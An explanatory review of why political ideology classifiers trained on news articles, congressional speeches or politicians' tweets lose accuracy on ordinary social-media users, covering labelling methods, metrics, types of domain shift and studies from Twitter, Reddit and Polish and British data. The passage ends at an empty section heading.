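# Why political ideology classifiers trained on news or parliamentary speech lose accuracy on social media

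## How ideology classifiers work and what domain shift does to them

A political ideology classifier is a program that assigns a text a position on the political spectrum, usually left, centre or right. Researchers use classifiers to measure the slant of newspapers and legislators, and companies use them to guess their users' leanings. Most classifiers learn from examples: a researcher collects texts whose positions are already known, and the program finds patterns that go with each position. The researcher then applies the program to new texts. It often classifies 80 to 90 per cent of them correctly when they are of the same kind as the examples, but often far fewer when they are of another kind.

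In this research, a domain is a body of text with its own authors, style, length, subjects and period, such as floor speeches, news articles or tweets. Researchers train a classifier on texts from a source domain and apply it to a target domain. Social media is a common target because labels are plentiful for speeches and news articles but scarce for posts by ordinary people, most of whom never state their politics online.

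The three-way scale simplifies political views. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, point out that left and right each range from moderate to extreme, that a single axis combines economic views with views on human rights, and that one text can support the left on one subject and the right on another. The output is meaningless for a text that is not about politics. In the American data that dominates the field, "left" mostly means liberal or Democratic views and "right" means conservative or Republican ones.

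### Where the labels come from

A classifier can learn only the distinction recorded in its labels. Researchers label a text by its author's party, by a rating of the outlet that published it, by the author's survey answers about their own ideology, or by the judgement of someone who reads it.

Party is the simplest label. In *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, Yan, Das and colleagues (2019) labelled speeches in the Congressional Record, the transcript of debates in the US Congress, by the speaker's party. Hardly anyone would dispute such labels, but they record membership, which is coarser than ideology. Yan and colleagues also trained a program on House members' speeches to estimate each member's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure that uses votes to place legislators between −1 (most liberal) and +1 (most conservative). The estimates separated the two parties well but gave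 almost no information about who was moderate within each party.

News articles carry no party label, so researchers usually use a rating of the outlet instead, very often from AllSides, an American website that rates news media. In one of its methods, which AllSides (2026) introduced with a review of the political website The Bulwark, six reviewers from the left, centre and right judge 15 headlines and 7 full articles, and the outlet receives a weighted average of their scores. The review moved The Bulwark from Lean Right, which covers +1 to +3 on the −6 to +6 scale in AllSides' *Editorial Philosophy*, to Left, at −3.57, although the reviewers noted that bias varied from article to article. Many datasets merge "lean right" into "right", so the same Bulwark articles would be labelled "right" in them before the review and "left" after it.

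Distant supervision means labelling a text by a known fact about its author or outlet, without reading it. Party labels are one example. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, tested the assumption that an article shares its outlet's label on 34,737 articles from AllSides and found that the two labels differed in only 3.11 per cent of cases.

Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, give reason to doubt that outlets and articles match as closely as that figure suggests. They had online workers read 10,502 political articles from fifteen US outlets and based their main results on readers who did not know the outlet. In the descriptive news of the *New York Times*, about 20 per cent of articles leaned left on balance, 10 per cent leaned right and 70 per cent were neutral, so labelling them all "left" would be correct for about one in five. Outlet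 labels fit opinion pieces better; 63 per cent of those from Fox News leaned right. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the workers judged whether an article was favourable or unfavourable to each party, which is narrower than ideology, and AllSides picks articles to represent a side of a story, which probably favours typical examples. Still, outlet labels seem likely to mark as left or right many articles that a reader would find neutral. A classifier can fit those labels only through a source shortcut, a feature such as house style that reveals who published a text and so predicts its label without expressing ideology.

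There is also some direct evidence that more data does not make up for this. A 2019 competition on detecting extremely partisan news offered 754,000 articles labelled according to their outlet and 1,273 labelled by hand, some of which were reserved for testing. According to Baly and colleagues, the best systems all did better when they ignored the articles labelled by outlet.

Surveys avoid having to infer an author's ideology by asking the author directly. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, asked 3,938 Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. For comparison, they built a second dataset in the style of earlier work, using people who followed all four of the prominent politicians chosen from one side and none of the four from the other. These followers used political terms more than three times as often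 as even the most extreme groups in the survey. Labels based on public behavior select politically engaged people, whereas a survey also includes those who rarely mention politics.

People can also label texts by reading them, but they draw the line between slanted and neutral in different places. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had two trained researchers label 60 news items from their titles and short excerpts. The two matched the outlet-based label on 90.0 and 81.7 per cent of items, and both chose "centre" more often than the outlet ratings did. The paper therefore treats outlet labels as a reference convention rather than the truth. Agreement can be much weaker on single sentences. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) compiles figures showing that experts labelling sentences for media bias reached about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement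 and 0 is chance, while crowd workers did no better than chance. The comparison is rough because those readers judged bias in general, a concept that *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) found only loosely defined across the literature. But a tweet is about as long as a sentence, so human labels for tweets may well be just as noisy.

### Two kinds of classifier

The older kind counts words. In the version that Yan and colleagues used, the program puts the text into lower case, cuts words down to their stems, drops very common ones and counts the remaining pairs of neighbouring words. It then applies a weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies each count by a factor that shrinks as more texts contain the pair. In the textbook form the factor is log(N/n), for N texts of which n contain the pair, so a pair that occurs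 in every text counts for nothing. The text is now a long list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, one for each pair, and logistic regression turns the list into a probability:

P(right | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Training finds the constant b and the weights w that best fit the labelled texts. In the debate over privatising Social Security, for instance, Democrats typically spoke of "private accounts" and Republicans of "personal accounts", so "personal accounts" would get a positive weight and "private accounts" a negative one. A phrase that never occurred in training gets no weight. If a tweet contains only such phrases, the sum reduces to b, so the classifier gives all such tweets the same answer.

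The newer kind is the fine-tuned transformer, of which BERT is the best-known example. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. BERT's developers first trained it to fill in missing words in a large amount of general text, without political labels. To make a classifier, researchers add a small output layer with one score per class and train the whole network further on labelled political texts. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar representations, so the model can often handle a phrase that was not in the labelled texts. Spinde and colleagues credit transformers with significant gains in detecting media bias between 2019 and 2022.

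BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) describes splitting longer articles into overlapping windows, classifying each and taking a majority vote. Volf and Simko discarded everything after the first 256 tokens and saw no measurable loss, presumably because most political articles show their leaning early. Tweets fit easily within the limit, but they give the classifier too little text to work with, and a longer window doesn't fix that.

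### How researchers score a classifier

Researchers usually test a classifier first by cross-validation. They divide the labelled texts into equal parts, typically five or ten, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Testing on texts left out of training detects memorisation, but not dependence on the domain, because the training and test texts come from the same domain.

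Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. Random guessing gets 50 per cent on two equally common classes and 33 per cent on three. A score of 60 per cent is therefore a fifth of the way from chance to perfect accuracy in a two-way task, and two fifths of the way in a three-way task. If one class is more common than the others, always choosing it beats random guessing. On the *New York Times* news articles above, a program that always answered "centre" would be 70 per cent accurate.

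The F1 score addresses part of that problem. For a given class, precision is the share of texts assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall is the share of texts belonging to the class that are assigned to it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average of F1 over the classes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that random guessing between two balanced classes gives a macro F1 of about 0.5. A classifier that gives every text the same label scores lower, 0.33 with two balanced classes and 0.17 with three, because F1 is zero for every class it never predicts. A macro F1 far below chance is often a sign that a classifier is giving nearly every text the same label.

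AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the classifier ranks a random text of one class above a random text of the other. Chance is 0.5, even when the classes differ in size. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues used AUC to compare two datasets, with political words as features. Logistic regression reached 0.972 in cross-validation on users who followed politicians. On survey respondents, it reached 0.785 separating very conservative from very liberal users, and 0.590 separating moderate conservatives from moderate liberals. The platform and the method were the same throughout, so most of the difference must come from who was in the dataset and how they got their labels.

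AUC measures how well a classifier ranks tweets from left to right, so an AUC of 0.83 does not mean that it labels 83 per cent of them correctly. If a classifier scores every tweet too far to the right, the ranking and the AUC can stay the same while most left-leaning tweets fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

### What can differ between two domains

Let x stand for a text as the classifier represents it and y for its label. P(x) then describes which texts are common in a domain, P(y) the shares of left, centre and right, and P(y|x) how likely each label is for a given text. Together they fix the joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

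P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in this joint distribution. Domain shift is any such difference between source and target that affects a classifier's performance. Its types differ in which factor of the distribution changes.

**Covariate shift** means that P(x) differs between the domains while P(y|x) stays the same. A demand to abolish the estate tax suggests a conservative whether it appears in a House speech or a tweet, but it may be common in the speeches and rare in the tweets, where jokes and hashtags make up more of the text. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes one standard remedy, giving more weight to training texts that are typical of the target domain. This can help only if the source domain contains some such texts.

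**Label shift** means that P(y) changes while P(x|y), the way each side writes, stays the same. A classifier trained on equal numbers of left and right texts might label 90 per cent of each correctly. If it is then applied to posts of which 80 per cent lean left, its accuracy is still 90 per cent. But of every 100 posts it now marks 26 as right-leaning, and only 18 of those are, so precision for that class drops from 90 to 69 per cent and F1 from 0.90 to 0.78. If the new shares are known, Bayes' theorem gives a correction. The centre is harder to handle when the training data has no centre class. The tweet collection that Volf and Simko used is half Democrats and half Republicans, so a classifier trained on it alone has no correct label for a moderate.

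**Concept shift** means that P(y|x) itself differs, so the same text deserves a different label. Strict definitions, such as the one in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), also require P(x) to stay fixed, which it hardly ever does between news and tweets. In the Social Security debate, "personal account" pointed to a Republican, but on Twitter it usually means that the writer has another account for work. A word-counting classifier would still count the phrase as evidence of a Republican. A transformer has a better chance of distinguishing the two uses because it represents the phrase in context.

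Concept shift can also arise when the language stays the same but the labels come from a different source. A neutral *New York Times* report is labelled "left" if the label comes from the outlet and "centre" if it comes from someone reading the article. A classifier trained on outlet labels and tested on readers' labels will lose accuracy even on the same articles. Yan and colleagues similarly concluded from their own data that speaking as a Democrat or a Republican in Congress and writing for a left or right website are distinct concepts. There is no general way to correct for this shift, because nobody can infer from unlabelled texts how the relation between text and label has changed.

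A move from news to tweets usually involves all of these at once, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show which of them caused it.

### Length, and the unit of prediction

In the datasets that Volf and Simko collected, tweets average 18 words and full news articles average between about 500 and 1,100, depending on the dataset. A hypothetical example shows how much this difference in length could affect accuracy on its own. Suppose that partisan phrases occur at random in both articles and tweets, on average once per 100 words, and that a two-way classifier is 90 per cent accurate when a text contains at least one such phrase and otherwise has to guess. A text of n words contains at least one phrase with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

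| Words in the text (invented example) | Chance of at least one partisan phrase | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 57% |
| 50 | 39% | 66% |
| 100 | 63% | 75% |
| 200 | 87% | 85% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | 90% |

In this example, 18 per cent of 20-word tweets contain a partisan phrase. The classifier is right about 90 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.18 × 90 + 0.82 × 50, or about 57 per cent. The 33-point loss is pure covariate shift, since every phrase means what it did before. Retraining on tweets would recover none of it, because the other 82 per cent contain no partisan phrase to learn from. Real tweets differ from the example because people compress what they write and partisan phrases cluster, but accuracy still rises with length. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) reports that accuracy on tweets rises to 0.864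 once 100 or more words are available.

The unit of prediction (one tweet, one article or everything a person has written) can therefore matter as much as the choice of method. In the invented example, if the classifier labels 101 tweets by one person and its errors are independent, the majority label is correct about 93 per cent of the time, even though each label is barely better than a coin toss. Using only the 18 or so tweets that contain a partisan phrase makes the majority label almost certain to be correct.

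Real data show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, infer whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from their comments in nonpolitical forums. Treating all of a user's comments in one forum as a single text, the model had a macro F1 of 0.606 per text. The score rose to 0.799 per user when each user's label was decided by a vote among only the texts on which the model reported most confidence. On the debating site Debate.org, the same step raised the score only from 0.619 to 0.685, perhaps because users there had written about six texts each, compared with 23 on Reddit. Yan and colleagues' word-counting classifier also did better with more text, with an AUC of 0.83 on single speeches and about 0.94 on all of a House member's speeches together, although the two tests covered different years and members.

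High scores for classifying Twitter users from many tweets each, up to 3,200 in the study by Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier can label a single tweet. Pooling a user's tweets also removes only the errors that vary from one tweet to the next. Under concept shift, the classifier may misread the same habit of speech each time the person uses it, and adding more tweets will not correct that error.

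## Classifiers trained on politicians' tweets, tested on ordinary users

Politicians' tweets are convenient training data because every author's party is publicly known, the tweets are plentiful and most of them are about politics. But researchers usually want to classify the general public, whose tweets are different. In *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter* (2022), BERT distinguished politicians' tweets from those of other accounts with 76 per cent accuracy.

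A classifier trained on politicians can lose accuracy on the public for two reasons. Ordinary users may be harder to classify whatever the training data, or the classifier may have learned from the wrong people. Retraining on ordinary users helps only with the latter. Let A(s→t) be the accuracy of a classifier trained on group s and tested on group t. The drop from politicians (s) to the public (t) then splits into two parts:

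A(s→s) − A(s→t) = [A(s→s) − A(t→t)] + [A(t→t) − A(s→t)]

The first bracket is the difficulty gap, which remains after retraining, and the second is the transfer loss, which retraining recovers. The split is approximate when the training sets differ in size, because a small training set lowers A(t→t) and makes the transfer loss look smaller than it is.

### Three groups of Twitter users

Cohen and Ruths (2013) were the first to measure the drop, in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*. Earlier papers, including one of Ruths's own, had reported accuracies above 90 per cent for politicians, people listed in party directories and people who stated their politics in their profiles. Cohen and Ruths suspected that such users were unusually easy to classify. In May 2012 they assembled three groups of American users and collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user.

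The "political figures" were 397 governors, senators and representatives. The "politically active" group had 1,837 people whose profiles declared a party or ideology. Cohen and Ruths checked the profiles by hand to exclude ones like "Can't stand liberals!". The "politically modest" group, meant to represent ordinary users who sometimes mention politics, had 262 people in the paper's table but 327 in its text.

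The modest group was the hardest to label. Cohen and Ruths began with 10,000 users whose profiles mentioned no party and no partisan hashtag. Reading 1,000 tweets for each user was impractical, so they used hashtags to find a few political ones. They took the hashtags that politicians had used more than 50 times and counted a hashtag as partisan if one party's uses outnumbered the other's by at least 75, and as neutral otherwise. They then picked up to ten tweets per user that contained a neutral hashtag and dropped users who had none. For each of 1,500 users, five paid crowd workers read the selected tweets and chose Republican, Democrat or unknown. A user entered the dataset if at least three workers agreed on a party.

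Selecting users by partisan hashtags would have inflated the classifier's accuracy. This method would have selected people who tweet like politicians, and the crowd workers would probably have relied on the same hashtags to label them. The classifier could then have predicted the labels from the hashtags.

The neutral hashtags did not fully remove this problem. The rule compares raw counts, so a hashtag that Republicans used 60 times and Democrats never used would pass as neutral. The tag #tcot ("top conservatives on Twitter") was the 26th most common among modest users but the 312th among active ones, which suggests that the modest group included some committed partisans. Requiring three workers to agree also removed people whose politics were hard to read, so the typical Twitter user is probably harder to classify than the users who remained.

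The main classifier was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. Its features were the words, phrases, hashtags and mentions most typical of each party, and counts such as how many accounts a user followed. A second method, based on topics, did about as well. Cohen and Ruths first trained and tested classifiers within each group, using ten-fold cross-validation.

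| Group | Accuracy within the group | Tweets with highly partisan hashtags | Overlap between the two parties' topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political figures | 91% | 44% | 37% |
| Politically active | 84% | 32% | 48% |
| Politically modest | 68% | 24% | 61% |

Democrats made up 157 of the 262 modest users, so a program that always answered "Democrat" would have scored 60 per cent, only about eight points below the classifier's 68 per cent.

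The other two columns help explain the decline. "Highly partisan" hashtags are the quarter of hashtags that differ most between the parties, so people who chose hashtags without any preference would use them in about 25 per cent of tweets. Modest users' rate was almost exactly that. Topic overlap is the share of topics discussed by either party's users that were common to both. Republicans and Democrats in the modest group mostly talked about the same things, which were rarely the politicians' subjects. For example, #obamacare ranked 5th among political figures and 4,113th among modest users.

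### Two readings of the cross-group results

Cohen and Ruths then trained a classifier on each whole group and tested it on the other two. They concluded that classifiers "simply will not transfer across datasets". But their table has no label showing whether the rows or the columns are the training groups, and the size of the transfer loss depends on which they are.

| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy if rows are the training groups | Accuracy if columns are the training groups |
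|---|---|---|
| Figures → active | 72% | 62% |
| Figures → modest | 66% | 54% |
| Active → figures | 62% | 72% |
| Active → modest | 69% | 57% |
| Modest → figures | 54% | 66% |
| Modest → active | 57% | 69% |

If the table's rows are the training groups, a classifier trained on politicians labels 66 per cent of modest users correctly, compared with 68 per cent for one trained on modest users. The drop from 91 per cent on politicians to 66 per cent on modest users then consists of a difficulty gap of 23 points and a transfer loss of 2, which is within the sampling error for 262 people. In that case, collecting labels for ordinary users would barely have improved accuracy. If the columns are the training groups, the classifier trained on politicians labels only 54 per cent of modest users correctly, below the 60 per cent from always answering "Democrat", and the transfer loss is 14 points.

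The paper's introduction gives a third figure, 11 per cent, for classifiers trained on politicians and tested on modest users. If the table is right, this figure is wrong, because every number in the table is above 50. The figure is also implausible. With two parties, reversing the answers of a classifier that is right 11 per cent of the time would make it 89 per cent accurate, so the politicians' Republican vocabulary would have to be a reliable sign of a Democrat among ordinary users. The text also describes the transferred classifiers as worse than random, which contradicts the table. Perhaps Cohen and Ruths wrote these passages about an earlier set of results. The publisher's page for the paper shows no correction.

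The table's rows seem more likely than its columns to be the training groups, but not by enough to base a conclusion on this table alone. Cohen and Ruths write that each classifier did about equally badly on the two groups it had not seen. Accuracy on those two groups differs by 6, 7 and 3 points if the rows are the training groups, and by 8, 15 and 3 points if the columns are, so the rows fit better. Rows are also the usual place for training data. However, the most partisan features of the political figures and the modest users overlapped by only 9 per cent, which makes the 2-point transfer loss under the row reading surprising. But a list of the most partisan features drawn from 262 people will contain many that are there by chance, so a small overlap does not prove that the two groups' political language differs much.

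### Users who stated their ideology in a survey

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues objected that crowd workers' guesses may not match what users believe. Their own survey avoided this problem, and they used it for a similar cross-group test, training logistic regression on one pair of groups, such as very conservative and very liberal respondents, and testing it on another. They did the same with their comparison set, 13,651 followers of politicians, who are about as partisan as the users in the older datasets.

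This table is also labelled inconsistently, with the rows given as the training groups in the text and the columns in the caption. The rows must be the training groups, because otherwise a classifier trained on followers would reach an AUC of 0.891 on moderates, while one trained on moderates themselves would reach only 0.590. The results below use a hand-picked list of political terms as features.

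| Trained on | Tested on very conservative v. very liberal | Tested on moderate conservative v. moderate liberal | Tested on followers of politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative v. very liberal | 0.785 | 0.589 | 0.928 |
| Moderate conservative v. moderate liberal | 0.727 | 0.590 | 0.891 |
| Followers of politicians | 0.766 | 0.625 | 0.972 |

In these tests, performance depends far more on who is in the test set than on who is in the training set. A classifier trained on moderates hardly works on moderates but ranks partisan followers well. When a classifier trained on followers is tested on the most ideological survey respondents instead of on followers, its AUC falls by 0.206. Only 0.019 of that drop is transfer loss, the part caused by training on followers rather than on those respondents. The classifier trained on followers also beats the one trained on moderates when both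 are tested on moderates, probably because it had over ten times as much training data.

This result depends on the choice of features. With 500 clusters of related words covering every subject, the same move from followers to the most ideological respondents produces a drop of 0.183, of which 0.077 is transfer loss. A term such as "obamacare" probably signals much the same thing in anyone's tweets, but an interest in a certain sport or television programme may correlate with conservatism among political enthusiasts and not among other people. A classifier that uses every word, as most do, can learn such associations and lose accuracy on people for whom they don't hold.

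Moderates are hard to classify because they rarely use political terms. These terms made up 2.6 to 3.0 per cent of the followers' words but only about 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of the words of moderate conservatives and moderate liberals. At 18 words per tweet, followers used one political term in every two tweets and moderates used one in about every 13. Only three political terms reliably distinguished the two moderate groups: "islamic" for the conservatives, and "rape" and "rights" for the liberals. Otherwise, the conservatives used more religious language, and the liberals swore more and wrote more about art.

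Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues also added the followers to the survey respondents' training data using EasyAdapt. This method gives every feature one weight shared by all groups and an extra weight for each group, so a word can count differently among followers and respondents. With political terms, the AUC on moderates rose from 0.590 to 0.613, still below the 0.625 from training on followers alone. With word clusters, the AUC fell slightly. Pooling the two datasets without EasyAdapt did worse than using it.

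### Training on citizens and testing on politicians

A classifier may score low on ordinary users because they write little about politics. Training on ordinary users and testing on politicians removes that explanation, because politicians write about politics all the time. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (Baran, Kajstura and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test in Poland with five parties.

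The researchers labelled ordinary users by the party whose politicians' tweets they had liked most often, leaving out anyone with fewer than ten likes. The labels matched human judgement for 95 per cent of the users whom annotators checked. The researchers then collected these users' tweets on four controversial subjects, removed hashtags, mentions and links, which could have revealed the party, and fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT. They reported micro F1, which is the share of correct labels when every text gets exactly one label.

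The classifier scored about 0.65 on other citizens' tweets but 0.35 on politicians' tweets. The drop may be larger than it looks, because Baran and colleagues describe the 0.35 as a score per profile, and combining 13 posts had raised the score for ordinary users to 0.85.

Some of the loss could still come from label shift, a difference in the mix of parties between the politicians' tweets and the users' tweets. The classifier correctly identified 75 per cent of tweets by supporters of Law and Justice, then the governing party, but only 7 per cent of those by supporters of the smaller Poland 2050. If the politicians' tweets were spread evenly over the five parties, the same mix among users would give an accuracy of 42 per cent, with no change in how each party's supporters write. The fall to 0.35 therefore does not clearly show that politicians and their voters use different language, although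 Baran and colleagues conclude that it does.

They also tested a change of subject while keeping the same kind of author. They trained the classifier on three of the four subjects and tested it on the fourth. It scored 0.40 on abortion, 0.45 on a media law, 0.46 on the government's "Polish Order" programme and 0.48 on the European Union and its court. A smaller training set may explain a little of the drop, but a new subject seems to have lowered scores nearly as much as a new kind of author. Much of what the classifier had learned was apparently how each party's supporters talk about a particular controversy, which does not help it with a new one.

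### The same people on non-political subjects

A British study went further by comparing political and non-political tweets from the same people. Kurnaz and Hale (2022), in *Top Gear or Black Mirror*, found Twitter users who had shared their results from voter advice applications, online quizzes that compare a person's views with the parties' positions. They labelled each user left or right depending on whether the quiz matched them better with Labour or the Conservatives. They then used a list of 433 political words to separate each user's political tweets from the rest, and balanced the left and right groups, which resulted in a sample of 728 users.

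A classifier trained and tested on political tweets reached an F1 of 0.81 per user, and one trained and tested on non-political tweets reached 0.70. When Kurnaz and Hale applied the best political classifier to the non-political tweets, it did no better than chance. Because the users and labels were the same, about 0.11 of the drop comes from non-political tweets being harder to classify and about 0.20 from the transfer. Retraining on non-political tweets recovers most of the drop here, unlike in the American survey.

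The method probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy. The classifier's input was each user's mixture of 150 topics rather than the words themselves. Another program had found those topics in the training tweets, and topics from election tweets fit tweets about football or gardening poorly. A transformer might have kept some accuracy.

The F1 of 0.70 also shows that people reveal something of their politics when they write about other things, but the signal is weak. Even among the topics that differed most between left and right, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Kurnaz and Hale raised the F1 to 0.90 by keeping only the classifier's more confident predictions, but this left 56 per cent of users unclassified. People who publish their quiz results are also presumably more interested in politics than most people, even if their other tweets are not about it.

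### Follows and retweets instead of text

Cohen and Ruths suggested looking beyond the text, at whom a person follows. The best-known method of this kind, which the political scientist Pablo Barberá published in 2015, places users and politicians on one ideological scale and assumes that people tend to follow politicians close to themselves. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) applies the same model to retweets. The probability that user i retweets politician j is

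P = 1 / (1 + e^−(λⱼ + ηᵢ − γ(φⱼ − θᵢ)²))

Here λⱼ is the politician's popularity, ηᵢ is the user's interest in politics, and φⱼ and θᵢ are their positions on the scale. The probability of a retweet falls as the distance between the two positions grows, and γ sets how quickly it falls. The program chooses the positions that best fit the observed retweets, without using the text of any tweet. For 32,000 users, the resulting scores correlated at 0.91 with scores based on follows.

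*Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) compared text and network methods on the same people. The team collected the accounts of about 14,000 Americans who had tweeted about the 2020 election and whose profiles contained a word such as "conservative" or "democrat". For 655 of them, the team had hand-checked labels and all the data the methods needed. The best text classifiers, all fine-tuned transformers, were 97.5 to 97.8 per cent accurate. Label propagation, which spreads party labels from users whose party is known to accounts connected with them by retweets, reached 97.2 per cent, and Barberá's method reached 96.4.

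Text therefore works as well as networks for this kind of user. But these users resemble Cohen and Ruths's active group, since they state their politics in their profiles, so the result has little bearing on users who don't.

Network-based methods may transfer better than text classifiers. Pelrine and colleagues trained label propagation on politicians and tested it on ordinary users, but they did not run the same test on a text classifier.

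| Signal | Accuracy on the public, trained on the public | Accuracy on the public, trained on politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the user follows | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Accounts that follow the user | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Retweets | 97.9% | 95.7% |
| Hashtags | 92.6% | 82.1% |
| Quotes (retweets with a comment) | 96.7% | 67.8% |
| Mentions | 92.0% | 58.2% |

Following and retweeting usually express agreement, so their relation to party is much the same for politicians and ordinary users. Politicians often quote their opponents to rebut them, which may be why quotes transfer badly. This looks like concept shift, which can affect network data as much as words. How well a signal transfers also depends on the method. In a 2022 conference draft, Pelrine and colleagues used a neural network on the same signals, and training on politicians lowered accuracy on the public from 89.8 to 81.3 per cent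 for retweets and from 86.2 to 72.5 per cent for the accounts a user follows.

The draft also includes a test on people who had not announced their politics. The team matched Twitter users to voter registration records by name and county and tested several network methods on 280 of them. Label propagation on retweets was 81.0 per cent accurate, compared with 89.8 per cent on users with political profiles. The accuracy of Barberá's method fell less, from 86.5 to 81.3 per cent. Some of the errors probably come from wrong matches or from people whose registration no longer reflects their views. Still, other users are harder to classify than partisans even when a classifier does not rely on text.

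RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was 89.2 per cent accurate in the draft of the paper and 97.5 per cent accurate in the published version. Between the two, a third annotator settled disputed labels, the team dropped 70 users whose party nobody could determine, and the training labels became more accurate. Other details also changed, but cleaner labels are the most obvious explanation for the improvement. Errors in the crowd workers' labels may also explain part of the low accuracy on Cohen and Ruths's modest users.

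Text is available for anyone who posts, including users whom network methods cannot classify. In the dataset behind *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024), most users never interacted with a politician or pundit, so Barberá's model has no data on them. According to *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024), collecting the accounts that users follow also became infeasible at scale after Twitter ended its special access for academics.

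### Newer tests on ordinary users

Researchers now also need methods that work across platforms. Ameen and Healey (2026), in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, built one for Bluesky, whose users lean left, and Truth Social, whose users lean right. They used a language model to convert 1.3 million posts into vectors, grouped similar posts into 36 clusters, and labelled each cluster by the AllSides ratings of the news outlets its posts linked to. They then used the direction from a left-labelled cluster to a right-labelled one as a scale for placing any post, with or without a link.

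The scores correlated with outlet ratings on a separate collection of tweets, so the scale carries over to a platform that wasn't used to build it. But the check works only for posts that link to a rated outlet. The Bluesky data contained about 23,000 such citations in 644,000 posts, and the Truth Social data about 33,000 in 672,000. People who share news are probably more political than those who don't, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy for everyone else.

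Lee and colleagues recently found that ordinary users' texts are hard to classify by ideology. They trained conventional classifiers on texts by Debate.org and Reddit users, on topics from religion to music, and tested them on texts from the same site. The best macro F1 per text was 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.579 on Reddit, not far above chance. GPT-4o did somewhat better without any training on these users, at 0.647 and 0.624. Because the conventional classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of people, transfer loss cannot explain their low scores.

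## Classifiers trained on congressional speech, tested on partisan media and television

Economists and political scientists have often identified partisan language in congressional speeches and then looked for it in the news media. This is a bigger change of setting than moving from politicians to ordinary users on the same platform.

### Scoring newspapers by phrases from Congress

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured the slant of 433 US daily newspapers, which together had 74 per cent of the country's daily circulation. Nobody had labelled the papers' articles for slant, but every member of Congress has a known party and constituency, so Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated how closely each paper's news coverage in 2005 resembled the language of a Republican or a Democrat in Congress.

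To choose the phrases, they first counted all two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record. They dropped those that were too rare or too common in newspapers, which removed procedural language such as "yield the remainder of my time". Of the remaining phrases, they kept the 1,000 whose use differed most clearly between the parties according to a chi-squared test. One of these was "death tax", the Republican name for the estate tax. Republicans used it 365 times and Democrats 35 times, while Democrats said "estate tax" 195 times and Republicans 46 times.

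The next step linked phrases to ideology. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the ideology y of each member of Congress by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's constituency. For each phrase p, they fitted a straight line that predicts the phrase's share f of a member's partisan phrases from the member's ideology:

fₚ = aₚ + bₚy

The slope bₚ is positive for a phrase that Republicans favour and negative for one that Democrats favour. For each newspaper n, they then found the ideology that best accounts for the paper's use of all 1,000 phrases:

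ŷₙ = Σ bₚ(fₚₙ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

The result estimates how Republican a constituency would be if its member of Congress spoke like the newspaper. The estimate is correct on average only if a newspaper's other reasons for using a phrase are unrelated to the phrase's slope. Under this assumption about domain shift, newspapers may differ from politicians in which phrases they use, as long as the differences don't favour one party's phrases.

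The assumption failed for the *Chicago Defender*, a newspaper for Black readers. Its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean, largely because it often used the phrase "African American". In Congress the phrase was a strong sign of a liberal, but in the *Defender* it presumably described the people in the news. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the newspaper. Quotations could cause a milder form of the same problem, since a reporter who quotes a Republican on the "death tax" need not share the Republican's view. About 10 per cent of the phrase uses they checked were in quotations, compared with 36 per cent for "death tax".

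The scores were noisy even for members of Congress, with a correlation of 0.61 with members' actual ideology, so ideology accounted for 37 per cent of the variation. If newspapers' scores are equally noisy, the other 63 per cent of the variation between papers is noise. Among papers that used the phrases at least 25,000 times, the correlation with readers' ratings on the website Mondo Times was 0.40. Some of the mismatch comes from the ratings, because many papers had only a few and readers were also judging the opinion pages.

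A method this noisy can still be useful for whole newspapers because it averages over so much text. The average paper used the 1,000 phrases more than 13,000 times in the year. Suppose that 52 per cent of one paper's partisan phrases are Republican and 48 per cent of another's. With 13,000 independent uses each, chance would typically move these shares by only about 0.4 points, so the two papers are easy to tell apart. But someone guessing which paper a single phrase came from would be right only 52 per cent of the time. A paper that printed 50 articles a day would publish about 18,000 a year, more than its total number of partisan phrases, so many articles would not contain even one.

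Averaging also reduces the error from phrases that mean something different in newspapers. One misleading phrase among 1,000 usually has little effect on a newspaper's score, although the *Defender* was an exception. In a single article, that phrase may be the only evidence of ideology.

### Three collections of partisan text

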